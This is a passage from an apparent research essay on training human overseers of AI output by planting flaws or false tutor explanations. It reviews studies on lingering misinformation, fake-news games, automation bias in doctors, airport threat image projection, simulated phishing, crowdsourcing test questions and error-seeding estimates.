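The most serious worry about a lying tutor is that people may keep believing what it said. Psychologists call this the continued-influence effect. In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet was empty. Many people remembered the correction but still relied on the paint and gas to explain the fire. They did this less when the reports offered another cause, such as arson.

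People who are told only that an explanation was false seem to fall back on it because they have nothing to replace it with. The organiser should therefore use the debriefing to give trainees a correct explanation for each false one.

The effects of false feedback about a person's own performance can persist too. In 1975, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and gave them made-up scores. Even after learning that the scores were invented, people given high scores rated their ability higher than people given low scores did. A fuller debriefing, which explained how such impressions persist, largely removed the difference. If the tutor has falsely praised a trainee for approving a bad summary, the trainee may need the same explanation.

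Having trainees repair the flaw themselves might work better than having them read a correction. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) had 400 adults practise turning word problems into equations. After each attempt, some saw only the correct answer, some also read a general explanation or one tailored to their error, and some worked with an AI tutor that asked guiding questions until they found the answer.

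People given guiding questions corrected 64% of their errors this way and scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on a later test than people who read explanations, but their session took nearly twice as long. Neither kind of explanation was reliably better than seeing only the answer. But these were people's own mistakes, and a falsehood from a trusted tutor may be harder to correct.

Debriefing doesn't correct every false belief, so trainees who accept more falsehoods during an exercise tend to leave with more of them. Suppose an exercise contains 20 false explanations and the debriefing fails to correct one in ten of those a trainee accepts. A beginner who catches 15% of the false explanations accepts 17 and leaves with 1.7 false beliefs on average, while someone who catches 80% accepts four and leaves with 0.4. For a similar reason, Li suggests keeping chatbots out of the first lessons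 on a topic, so that students learn something about it before they have to deal with the chatbots' errors.

Waiting helps only if trainees get that knowledge from somewhere other than the AI tutor, because otherwise they may share its mistakes. They would need to learn at least the basic standards of evidence from textbooks or human experts before the exercise begins.

A trial could measure the harm by asking trainees, a month or two later, about the rules that the tutor misstated. If they endorsed the false versions more often than people who had never heard them, the organiser would have to weigh that against any gain in catching flaws.

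### Deceiving trainees

Unannounced errors can make people doubt their own knowledge instead of the tutor. Researchers asked seven engineering students to tell AutoTutor, a conversational tutoring program, that the currents in a circuit's branches multiply to give the total. Its designers had set it to accept doubtful answers because they thought rejecting a correct answer would do more harm than accepting a wrong one. AutoTutor therefore accepted the wrong answer, then stated that the currents add. None of the students recognised this as a teaching strategy. Several were confused, and one wondered whether he really knew electrical engineering.

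Deception also raises a question of consent. People who enrol in a course normally assume the teacher is trying to tell the truth, and a trainee who later discovers otherwise may stop trusting the course as well as the tutor. The obvious remedy is for the organiser to announce that some explanations will be false and to promise to correct all of them by a fixed time. Trainees can then agree to the deception without knowing where it will occur.

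Telling learners that flaws may be planted need not spoil the exercise. Li's learners knew to look for problems and could earn money by finding them, yet they missed most of the errors. The physics students mentioned earlier were also warned that their AI "Peer" made errors, and they still learned from it.

The harder choice is how widely the announcement should apply. If false explanations occur only in labelled sessions, trainees can trust the tutor in other sessions, but they may check its explanations only when warned. If any explanation in the course might be false, trainees have a reason to check all of them, but they may lose confidence in true explanations that they need. Labelled sessions seem better for beginners, who have the most to lose from doubting sound teaching. An organiser could then use false explanations throughout the course for trainees who have shown they know the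 subject.

The exercises may also harm some people more than others. In Li's experiment, people with less chatbot experience and non-native English speakers were less likely to report errors. Errors also lowered scores more among women and among people who knew less about statistics. Choosing overseers by their exercise scores could therefore penalise people for their first language. It would be fairer to use the scores only to see who needs more practice or a longer debriefing.

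## Experiments with wrong AI advice and fabricated news

Beginners often miss a tutor's errors because they don't know the subject. News readers, physicians and recruiters usually know enough to judge for themselves, so experiments with them can show whether exposure to falsehoods makes capable people more discerning or only more distrustful. Many researchers have mainly measured how often people reject falsehoods, but that rate can rise in either case.

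### Games about fabricated news

Bad News is a free browser game in which the player runs a fake-news operation. Over about 15 minutes, players gain followers by using six techniques, such as impersonating people, spreading conspiracy theories and discrediting opponents. A shorter game, Go Viral!, covers three techniques and deals only with COVID-19. The designers compare the games to vaccines, because a weakened dose of misinformation is supposed to help people resist the real thing. In early studies, players rated false headlines as less reliable after playing, and the designers concluded that the game worked.

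Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, tested whether players had only become more suspicious. Of 41 papers considered, five had usable ratings of both true and false headlines, given on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers treated each point as a possible cut-off between "false" and "true", calculated the hit rate and false-alarm rate at each, and plotted the pairs as a curve. The area under this curve is the chance that a person rates a random true headline above a random false one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement. Unlike d', this measure does not assume bell-curve distributions.

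They measured suspicion with an index. If H is the share of false headlines that people call false, and F is the share of true headlines that they call false, then

B″ = [HF − (1 − H)(1 − F)] / [HF + (1 − H)(1 − F)]

The index is −1 for someone who calls everything true and +1 for someone who calls everything false. The table shows the average before-to-after change, in standard deviations, for eight groups that played one of the games and five that played Tetris or did nothing.

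| | Game | Comparison | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telling true from false | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 (p = 0.61) |
| Readiness to call news false | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.41 (p = 0.012) |

The games made people more likely to call any headline false, but didn't clearly help them tell true headlines from false ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.08 runs from about −0.22 to 0.38, so the evidence against an improvement is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

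Suspicion alone can make ratings fall more for false headlines than for true ones, the pattern that had encouraged the designers. The same thing happened with the invented trainee A, whose hit rate rose more than the false-alarm rate. True headlines also got little attention in some studies. In one from 2021, people rated 18 false headlines and three true ones, and the main analysis left out the true ones.

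The researchers wrote most of the false headlines themselves, but the Go Viral! studies took theirs from fact-checking websites, so those flaws were natural rather than planted. In one of those studies, 151 people who had played the game were more suspicious immediately afterwards but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. A week later they did better, but so did 235 people who had played Tetris, probably because the later test's headlines were easier.

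In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) suggest two reasons why the game might fail to teach discernment. It gives people little practice in recognising true news, much like the baggage training that showed only threats. The techniques it teaches may also be poor signs of falsehood, since reputable newspapers sometimes publish polarising coverage too. Planted flaws could have the same weakness. If every overstated conclusion in an exercise is worded confidently, trainees may start to object to sound summaries that are worded confidently too.

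### The designers' reply

A team that includes designers of Bad News responded by adding feedback (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024, *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*). After the game, some players rated new headlines, named any manipulation technique in each, and learned whether they were right. A week later, everyone rerated the headlines from their pre-game test. Players who had received feedback judged both real news and misinformation more accurately than players who had not. In four further tests inside the games, the benefit came mainly from more accurate judgements of real news.

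These improvements were small. In the largest of the four tests, with 2,558 players, discrimination rose by 0.06 standard deviations with feedback and fell by 0.05 without it. Seabrooke and colleagues call such gains negligible. But suspicion rose by only 0.16 standard deviations with feedback, compared with 0.35 without it, so feedback may be more useful for limiting distrust than for improving discrimination. The players were not randomly assigned, because the researchers collected data with and without feedback at different times.

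Seabrooke and colleagues also re-examined the strongest result for the game without feedback, an improvement in discrimination of 0.45 standard deviations among 1,002 people in India. Everyone in that study saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so the later set might have been easier. They gave the same headlines to 150 Indian adults and swapped the sets for half of them. Discrimination, measured by the area under the curve, was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it, and suspicion did not clearly change either. People who saw the headlines in the original order did not improve, so the order alone does not explain the earlier result. Each test had only two true headlines, so chance could account for much of the disagreement between the two studies.

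The newest meta-analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), reanalysed 33 experiments on games and videos, with 37,025 participants. It found that both improved people's ability to tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more suspicious overall. Co-author Sander van der Linden helped develop the game Bad News.

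Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, considers this good evidence but points out that all 33 experiments come from the same extended research group. If they share a flaw, pooling them won't remove it. For example, the false headlines might contain obvious signs of falsehood that real misinformation lacks, and people could learn those signs and improve on every test, as the invented trainee C would. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, describe a separate signal-detection meta-analysis, but as of June 2025 they could not say whether such interventions improve discrimination or only make people more suspicious.

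The dispute matters less for transfer, because the tests generally used the same techniques the games had taught. In Leder's test a week after the game, players rated headlines they had already seen before playing. Even a clear improvement would not show whether people can spot kinds of falsehood they have not practised on.

People may also fail to use what they have learned. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, note that this kind of training helps people recognise manipulation when researchers ask them about it directly, but found that it had limited effect in a social media feed. An overseer who does well in an exercise might overlook a flaw during ordinary work, when nobody has asked them to look for one.

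The added suspicion can fade too. In one experiment that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed, players were still more suspicious 13 weeks after the game, but the researchers had tested them repeatedly in the meantime. In a similar experiment without those extra tests, the increase was no longer detectable after nine weeks.

### Wrong advice to people who know the job

Competent people often follow wrong advice from AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

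In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 other people judged whether a tutor's praise to a student was effective. They saw labels from an AI that was right 80% of the time. The table shows how often each group gave a wrong answer. For the praise task, the last column is calculated from the reported accuracy and the AI's error rate.

| | Wrong answers after wrong advice | Wrong answers after right advice |
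| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 75% | 19% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 55% | 18% |
| People who were not tutors | 80% | 11% |
| Trained tutors | 70% | 18% |

Experience apparently made radiologists more discerning. The most experienced ones resisted wrong advice more often than the others, without rejecting right advice more often. The trained tutors also resisted more wrong advice, but they rejected more right advice too, so a test with only wrong advice would have made their distrust look like expertise. If overriding the AI counts as flagging its label as wrong, the tutors' d' (a measure of how well they told wrong labels from right ones) was 0.40 and the other group's was 0.42. The tutors were therefore more willing to override the AI but no better at knowing when to do so. They were also no more accurate without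 the AI, with 70% correct compared with 71%.

People who saw written explanations from the AI, by contrast, accepted more wrong labels and rejected fewer right ones, and their accuracy did not clearly improve.

Instruction about AI doesn't fully protect people either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

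Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the altered set scored 73.3%. The adjusted gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. If the errors did not lower scores on the three cases with sound advice, they lowered scores on the other three by an average of about 28 points.

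Everyone had taken the course, so the trial shows that the course did not prevent the damage, but can't show whether it reduced the damage. The scores also average over cases with sound and flawed advice, so some of the loss could have come from physicians who noticed one error and then rejected good recommendations.

### Knowing how often the AI is wrong

People seem to work differently when they know that an AI is fairly weak. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* describes a field experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs each for a software engineering job. Some had no AI, and the others had one that was right about 99%, 85% or 75% of the time. Recruiters with an AI knew its quality before they started.

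Those with the 75% accurate AI spent more time on each application, followed its recommendations less automatically, and did better than those with the 85% accurate AI. The final results don't show how many good recommendations each group rejected. But people who rejected advice at random would have lost much of the benefit of an AI that was right three times out of four, so the first group's success suggests that they were also checking the recommendations, and they apparently learned where the AI tended to go wrong.

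This supports the idea behind a tutor that sometimes errs, and Trattner's argument that an assistant known to err may teach more. But the recruiters' alertness depended on what they believed about the AI they were using. If trainees practise with a tutor that misleads them one time in five and then learn that the AI they use at work is right 99% of the time, they may become less alert. The experiment did not test the recruiters later with a different AI.

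Vague warnings seem to have less effect than a known error rate. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of how people respond to false AI output and finds that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, medical students who had read the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes took its diagnostic advice about as often as students who had not read it. In another, countermeasures made people more skeptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims.

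Descriptions of where a system tends to fail look more promising. In one study, such descriptions improved error checking and appropriate reliance on three tasks. But Stringham's participants did worse when they applied them to the wrong subject. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. Most studies measure only reliance, so they can't show whether someone who rejected a false answer had checked it.

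*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tracked how people's trust in an AI changed as they saw it succeed and fail. Medical doctors made 30 diagnoses with a simulated AI that was right 71% of the time. For each one, they chose a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer, chose again, learned the correct diagnosis and then rated their trust from 0 to 10. When a doctor's first choice differed from the AI's, the doctor switched to a wrong AI diagnosis 26% of the time when trust was high and 8% when it was lower. But when trust was low, doctors did not switch to a correct AI diagnosis 68% of the time, compared with 40% otherwise.

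Distrust therefore made doctors less likely to follow the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason did not assign trust levels at random, so differences between doctors may explain part of this pattern. They then gave people reasons against the AI's answer when trust was high and reasons for it when trust was low. This reduced the two kinds of mistake, accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice, by up to 38% and raised accuracy by up to 20%. Forced pauses led people to accept less wrong advice but did not stop them from rejecting right advice.

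*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a second trial of AI-trained physicians, in which 72 of them diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light that showed whether to be suspicious, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

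The lights showed physicians where to look but may not have taught them to find errors without help. If all the models made the same mistake, the light could be green for a wrong recommendation. An organisation would want training to improve people's judgement even after the help is removed, but neither this trial nor Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments tested for that.

### When suspicion alone is worth its cost

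Some organisations may be content with overseers who are only more suspicious. If a missed flaw could cause a disaster and a false alarm costs half an hour, a lower criterion may be exactly what they need. Extra suspicion pays when

L/K > [(1 − p)/p] × (ΔF/ΔH)

where L is what the organisation saves by catching a flaw, K is the cost of a needless check, p is the share of outputs that are flawed, and ΔH and ΔF are the increases in the hit rate and false-alarm rate. With 2% of outputs flawed, there are 49 sound outputs for every flawed one. For trainee A, the break-even ratio is therefore 49 × 0.12/0.20, which is the earlier figure of about 29 false alarms per extra catch. If a needless check takes half an hour, A's suspicion pays when a caught flaw saves more than about 15 hours of work. That is probably true of an error in a drug trial, and probably not of one in a draft that three more people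 will read.

Further suspicion becomes steadily more expensive, because the most doubtful items are the first ones that people flag. For someone with A's ability, a d' of 1.28, the best criterion is

c = ln(49K/L)/d'

This gives the following rates.

| A caught flaw saves as much as | Best hit rate | Best false-alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 needless checks | 27% | 3% |
| 20 needless checks | 48% | 9% |
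| 50 needless checks | 74% | 27% |
| 100 needless checks | 88% | 47% |
| 500 needless checks | 99% | 88% |

In the bottom row, the overseer should flag nearly everything, so the organisation might as well send every output to the follow-up checkers. Suspicion is therefore most useful at intermediate stakes. When the stakes are very high, the organisation needs people who can tell flawed work from sound work, or enough staff to check everything thoroughly.

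The calculation also assumes that the follow-up check finds every flaw. If it finds only half, A's break-even ratio doubles to about 59. The calculation further assumes that an objection leads to a check, but a doctor who rejects a correct diagnosis without checking may harm the patient. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue similarly about news that disbelieving sound evidence about vaccines does more damage than believing that 5G towers cause COVID-19.

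Whether people need more suspicion also depends on how suspicious they already are. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined experiments with 194,438 participants and found that people judge false news more accurately than true news, so they err towards disbelief. The radiologists and tutors who received AI advice mostly erred the other way, accepting wrong advice. Added suspicion is therefore more likely to help overseers of AI than readers of news, provided someone checks what they flag.

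## Workplace programmes that plant tests among real work

Most of the experiments described so far lasted between an hour and a few weeks. Airports and large employers have planted tests in ordinary work for years, and their records show how people behave when checking is only one part of a busy day. These records are harder to interpret than experimental results, because staff, tests and threats change over time, and an organisation that tests everyone has no untested group for comparison.

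### Projected weapons at airport checkpoints

Threat image projection adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or other prohibited item to the X-ray of a real bag. The system chooses a random position and blends the item's colour and brightness with the objects it overlaps. Airports typically do this to 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether the item was a projection. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag. Screeners who miss a projection also get a message.

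Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, warn that screeners who encounter threats only as projections may assume a bag is safe once they learn from a message that it contains no projection. An overseer who flags a doubtful summary and then learns that nobody planted a flaw in it could make the same mistake. The airport remedy is frequent covert tests, in which people try to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

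Projections don't always look real either. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners at a European airport rated 600 projected images. In 17% of images the item seemed to pass through another object, such as the solid heel of a shoe, and in 15% it lay at an odd angle. About a quarter showed an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. Overall, 34% of images had at least one of these problems. The share was 65% when the item appeared among loose things in a tray and 8% when it appeared in a bag.

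*Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) tested whether such signs made the items easier to find. The researchers had 83 other screeners search the same 600 images and modelled how often screeners missed each item, allowing for factors such as clutter. Items at an odd angle were easier to find, and screeners would have missed them about 6.5 percentage points more often without the misalignment. Items that seemed to pass through other objects were no easier to find. About one image in six had a misaligned item, so correcting the misalignment would raise the airport's overall miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

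Some screeners say they recognise test images, and they may have done so with the misaligned ones. But an object at an odd angle may also be more noticeable, in which case a real bomb at the same angle would be easier to find too. The organiser of a planted-flaw exercise could run a similar check by asking experts to rate altered summaries for signs of editing, then seeing whether trainees catch the ones with more obvious signs more often.

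### How well the scores measure detection

Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projections that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years. They first measured reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people and not from luck. Longer tests are more reliable, and the airport's data closely followed the standard formula

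R = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

where r is the reliability of the original test and R is the reliability of a test k times as long. In the first half-year, 93 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum for a rough comparison. It took 357 to reach 0.9, the level that the researchers consider ideal when a score has consequences for someone's job.

Planted-flaw exercises would normally be much shorter. If overseers differed from one another as much as these screeners did, a score based on 20 altered summaries would have a reliability of about 0.33, so about two thirds of the variation in trainees' scores would be due to chance. An organiser could still use such scores to compare large groups, but they would be too unreliable for ranking individuals.

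The researchers also compared the projection scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which screeners found the item 79% of the time. The odds of finding it were almost 1.5 times as high for screeners whose projection scores were one standard deviation higher, equivalent to an increase from a 79% chance to about 85%.

This is good evidence that people who find more projections also find more real objects, but they may not be better at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones. The airport's system could not provide usable false-alarm rates, because screeners also stop bags for items such as oversized bottles of liquid. Someone like the invented trainee A, who objects more readily to everything, would do better on both projections and covert tests.

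Hit rates rose over the four years, and the records don't show why. Screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images, or the airport may have hired better screeners. The airport replaced at least a tenth of its images each year, so some could have stayed in use for many years. British screeners performed worse after their images changed, which suggests that familiarity had helped them. An organiser of planted flaws could tell skill from familiarity by adding some new items in each round and scoring them separately.

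The records also can't show whether the projections improve detection, because all the screeners saw them. Evidence on that has to come from programmes that withheld the training from some people.

### Simulated phishing

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations, and anyone who clicks sees a page that explains the email was a test and shows how to recognise phishing in future. This resembles a planted flaw followed by a debriefing, except that only people who fail the test are debriefed.

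*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a trial in which a large company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. A random half of the employees saw a lesson whenever they fell for an email. That half clicked on about 6.1% of the emails (3,593 clicks), compared with about 5.2% (3,087 clicks) for the other half. The employees assigned to see lessons also more often went on to do something dangerous, such as entering a password.

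A survey afterwards offered one possible reason. Among people who remembered the lesson, 43% said seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the page had blocked a real attack. Only 151 people completed the survey, so this explanation is tentative.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), a later trial, found a small benefit among 19,789 employees of a Californian hospital system over eight months. The hospital randomly assigned people to one of four kinds of lesson or to a control group that saw only an error page. People assigned to a lesson had 9.5% lower odds of failing later tests (95% confidence interval 5.0% to 13.7%). Averaged over the ten emails, their failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower. The table shows the results for five of the emails,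 with the four lesson groups averaged.

| Subject of the email | Clicked, no lessons | Clicked, lessons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

The choice of email affected click rates far more than the lesson did. If an employer sent the vacation email first and the login email last, the click rate would fall from 31% to about 3% even if nobody had learned anything. Without a control group, the employer could easily mistake that drop for evidence that the programme worked.

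One reason for the small effect is that people hardly looked at the lessons. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. People who had completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing later than people who had received one without finishing it, but people who finish optional lessons may be more careful to begin with. Selection could also explain the opposite result for non-interactive lessons, where people did worse with each additional lesson they completed, because only people who keep failing receive several.

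### Lessons or reminders

*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) reports a third trial, designed to separate the effect of a lesson's content from its effect as a reminder. Over six weeks, 4,554 employees received three simulated phishing emails. Lessons reduced later failures, but a message that only warned of consequences worked at least as well. Few people read the lessons, and even the employees with the most failures said the lessons contained nothing new. The researchers conclude that the benefit came from reminding people about phishing. Making the lesson compulsory for the most susceptible employees did not clearly help them, and showing it a day later worked as well as showing it at once.

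If planted flaws also work mainly as reminders, trainees would end up like the invented trainee D, who checks carefully only while expecting tests, and a single course would achieve little. The result about timing is more encouraging because it suggests that a debriefing can wait until the trainee has time to read it.

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, studied mandatory training before a simulated phishing test. At a financial technology firm, about 6,000 employees watched videos and took a quiz, and another 6,000 also practised finding warning signs in sample phishing emails. A control group of 462 had no training until after the study. Each person then received one simulated phishing email within three months. People clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails and 15.0% of the hard ones. Training made no significant difference to clicks or to reports of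 suspicious emails.

The control group was so small that the trial could have missed a benefit of two or three percentage points, which is more than Ho's lessons achieved. The comparison between the two trained groups is more informative. Each had 6,000 people, so the trial would probably have detected a difference of much more than one point, yet practice on examples gave no clear advantage over videos and a quiz. This is the phishing result closest to a planted-flaw exercise, and it is discouraging, although the exercises guided people to the suspicious parts instead of leaving them to search alone.

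*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 campaigns of test emails that a university sent to 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one email had a 20% chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9% for people who had not. Most of this gap seems to reflect lasting differences between people. After adjusting for those differences and for earlier clicks and reports, the researchers estimate that clicking and then seeing the lesson raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

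They also coded each email for persuasive tactics such as urgency, authority and the promise of money. In the model that gave the higher estimate, a click raised the chance of clicking on the next email by about 4 points if the two emails shared no tactics, and by about 11 if they used exactly the same ones. Someone who had learned to recognise the tactic that had just fooled them, as the invented trainee C would, should show the opposite pattern. But some people may be vulnerable to particular tactics, and the adjustments may not fully remove such differences. Everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so we can't tell from the records how people would have behaved without one.

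The same study found that some lesson pages, especially those that discussed emotions and urged people to report suspicious emails, were followed by almost no increase in clicking. Each page was used in only one campaign, so the page, the email and the date all changed together. These features are therefore best treated as ideas to test in a randomised trial.

In a smaller hospital study, Yeng (2026) primed some staff before a simulated attack. The primed staff clicked somewhat less often than the others, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

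### What employees know about the tests

In the large trials, employees knew that their employer sometimes sent simulated phishing emails. Help Net Security's *What keeps phishing training from fading over time* (2025) notes that this may have made staff at one European company more cautious than they would be in a real attack. It also reports that failures rose temporarily when new employees joined, so staff turnover can be mistaken for a change in skill. Random assignment keeps these problems from favouring one group, but the trials still measured responses to simulated emails rather than real attacks.

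Click rates also don't show how many genuine emails people ignored. In their first trial, Lain and colleagues found that employees were right about roughly 68% of the emails they reported as suspicious, or 79% if spam counts as correct. These figures combine employees who had lessons with those who didn't, so they can't show whether the lessons made anyone warier of genuine emails.

The same trial shows how an organisation can accidentally label its own tests. A short warning above an email reduced clicks from 3,964 to 1,427 in groups of equal size, a much larger effect than any lesson had. But the company put the warnings only on simulated emails, and the researchers acknowledge that employees may have learned to associate the warnings with exercises. If an organiser marks planted flaws in any consistent way, such as sending them in a different file format, trainees could learn to spot the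 mark instead of the flaw.

The trials are a strong reason not to rely on a brief lesson that people see only when they fail. They are less informative about an exercise in which trainees have time set aside, write down their reasons and receive a correction for every item. In Ho's trial, the median simulated email fooled only about 10% of recipients, so most people got no lesson from it. But 56% failed at least one test within eight months, so someone who passes one test may still need the debriefing.

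### Known-answer questions in data labelling

Companies that pay people online to label images or text often mix in questions whose answers they already know. Platforms commonly remove workers who get too many of these wrong. Average accuracy can rise because the weaker workers are gone, even if no one learns to label more carefully.

Companies tend to reuse known-answer questions because they are expensive to prepare, and the repetition can reveal which questions are tests. Suppose a company wants three people to label each of 10,000 images, and makes one question in ten a test, drawn from a set of 50. Workers would answer 30,000 ordinary questions and about 3,300 test questions, so each ordinary image would appear three times and each test image about 67 times. A single worker might not notice, but a group that compared notes could soon identify the tests.

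Alessandro Checco, Jo Bates and Gianluca Demartini showed in 2020 that workers can share information to spot likely test questions. They built a browser add-on that connected workers through a server and marked those questions. Workers who used it spent more time on the marked questions but did not neglect the others, and the overall quality of their work rose.

This is better than one might fear, but the workers spent extra time on test questions, so their scores on those could overstate the quality of the rest of their work. Researchers had also given them the tool, whereas people who build their own to save effort might well neglect the unmarked questions.

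Overseers who train together could compare notes in the same way to spot the tests, especially if their scores affect their jobs. An organiser can make this harder by showing each planted flaw to no more people than would see an ordinary item. Test scores can't show whether overseers neglect ordinary items, so the organiser would also need experts to recheck a random sample of those.

### Mammography test sets and clinical work

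Covert tests and simulated emails are planted, so they can't show whether a score predicts how well people find natural flaws. Breast screening allows a more direct comparison, because doctors eventually learn which women had cancer. Outside their clinical work, radiologists can also take test sets, which are collections of old mammograms with known outcomes.

Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*, had 83 US radiologists each read one of four sets of 109 mammograms. Two years later, 48 of them read a fifth set. The researchers ranked the radiologists by their test hit rates for women whom an expert panel would have called back for further examination, then compared this ranking with their hit rates for cancer in the clinic. The correlation was 0.15, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship.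 For correctly clearing women who did not need further examination, it was 0.14. Neither correlation was clearly different from zero.

The correlation for hit rates seemed to depend on the type of test. It was 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.69) in sets with 15 cancers, a third of them subtle, and close to zero in sets with 30 cancers.

Difficult cases probably help because almost everyone finds the obvious cancers, so those cases do little to distinguish better radiologists from worse ones. The researchers are less sure why fewer cancers would help. Perhaps radiologists flag cases more readily when cancers are common, as they may have done in Evans's experiment. If some adjust more than others, a test with many cancers would rank them differently from a test with few.

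The difference between the sets may also be partly due to chance. The correlation of 0.46 is based on 36 sets of results and the one near zero on 26, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 15. The clinical scores are also imprecise, because some radiologists had seen as few as ten cancers in the period studied, so even a perfect test would not correlate perfectly with them.

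If the pattern is real, an organiser who wants to predict how overseers will perform at work should use tests with few flaws, most of them hard to find. Such tests have to be long to be reliable. In the more predictive test sets, about 14% of items had flaws. At that rate, a trainee would have to judge about 660 summaries to encounter 93 flawed ones, the number of targets that gave a reliability of 0.7 at the airport. That is too many for a course, but an organisation could mix them into an overseer's ordinary work over a year, at about 13 a week.

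## Seeded bugs, and flaws written by AI

An organisation that plants flaws in the work its overseers review can count how many of them the overseers miss, but it usually cares more about how many natural flaws they miss. Software engineers have had a way to estimate that since the 1970s, but it works only if planted and natural flaws are about equally easy to find. Planted flaws used for training also need to resemble natural ones, because trainees will later have to recognise natural flaws.

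### Estimating how many flaws remain

The method comes from the computer scientist Harlan Mills. The organiser plants S bugs in a program, and testers then find s of them along with n natural bugs. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the testers have found about the same share of each, so

natural bugs in total ≈ nS/s

Suppose an organiser plants 20 flaws in a batch of AI-written summaries, and overseers find 16 of them plus 24 natural flaws. They caught 80% of the planted flaws, so the 24 should be about 80% of the natural ones. That gives an estimate of about 30 natural flaws in all (24 × 20/16), with about six still undetected.

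GeeksforGeeks' *Mills’ Error Seeding Model* states the assumption that testers are equally likely to detect seeded and natural errors. If natural flaws are only half as easy to find, the overseers caught 40% of them, and the true total is 24/0.4 = 60, which leaves 36 undetected instead of six. The organiser could not tell which case was true, because the counts would be the same in both. Chance adds more uncertainty. A hit rate of 16 out of 20 has a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 94%, which by itself puts the total anywhere from 25 to 43.

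Gerald Weinberg called the practice "bebugging". He wanted to use the same comparison to correct programmers' overconfidence by showing them how many errors they were probably missing.

A variant needs no planted flaws. If one overseer finds 20 natural flaws and a colleague working separately finds 24, with 16 in common, the same arithmetic again gives an estimated total of 30. But both people tend to find the obvious flaws, so the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. The problem gets worse if both learned the job from the same AI tutor, because they may then miss the same flaws.

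### How planted bugs differ from natural ones

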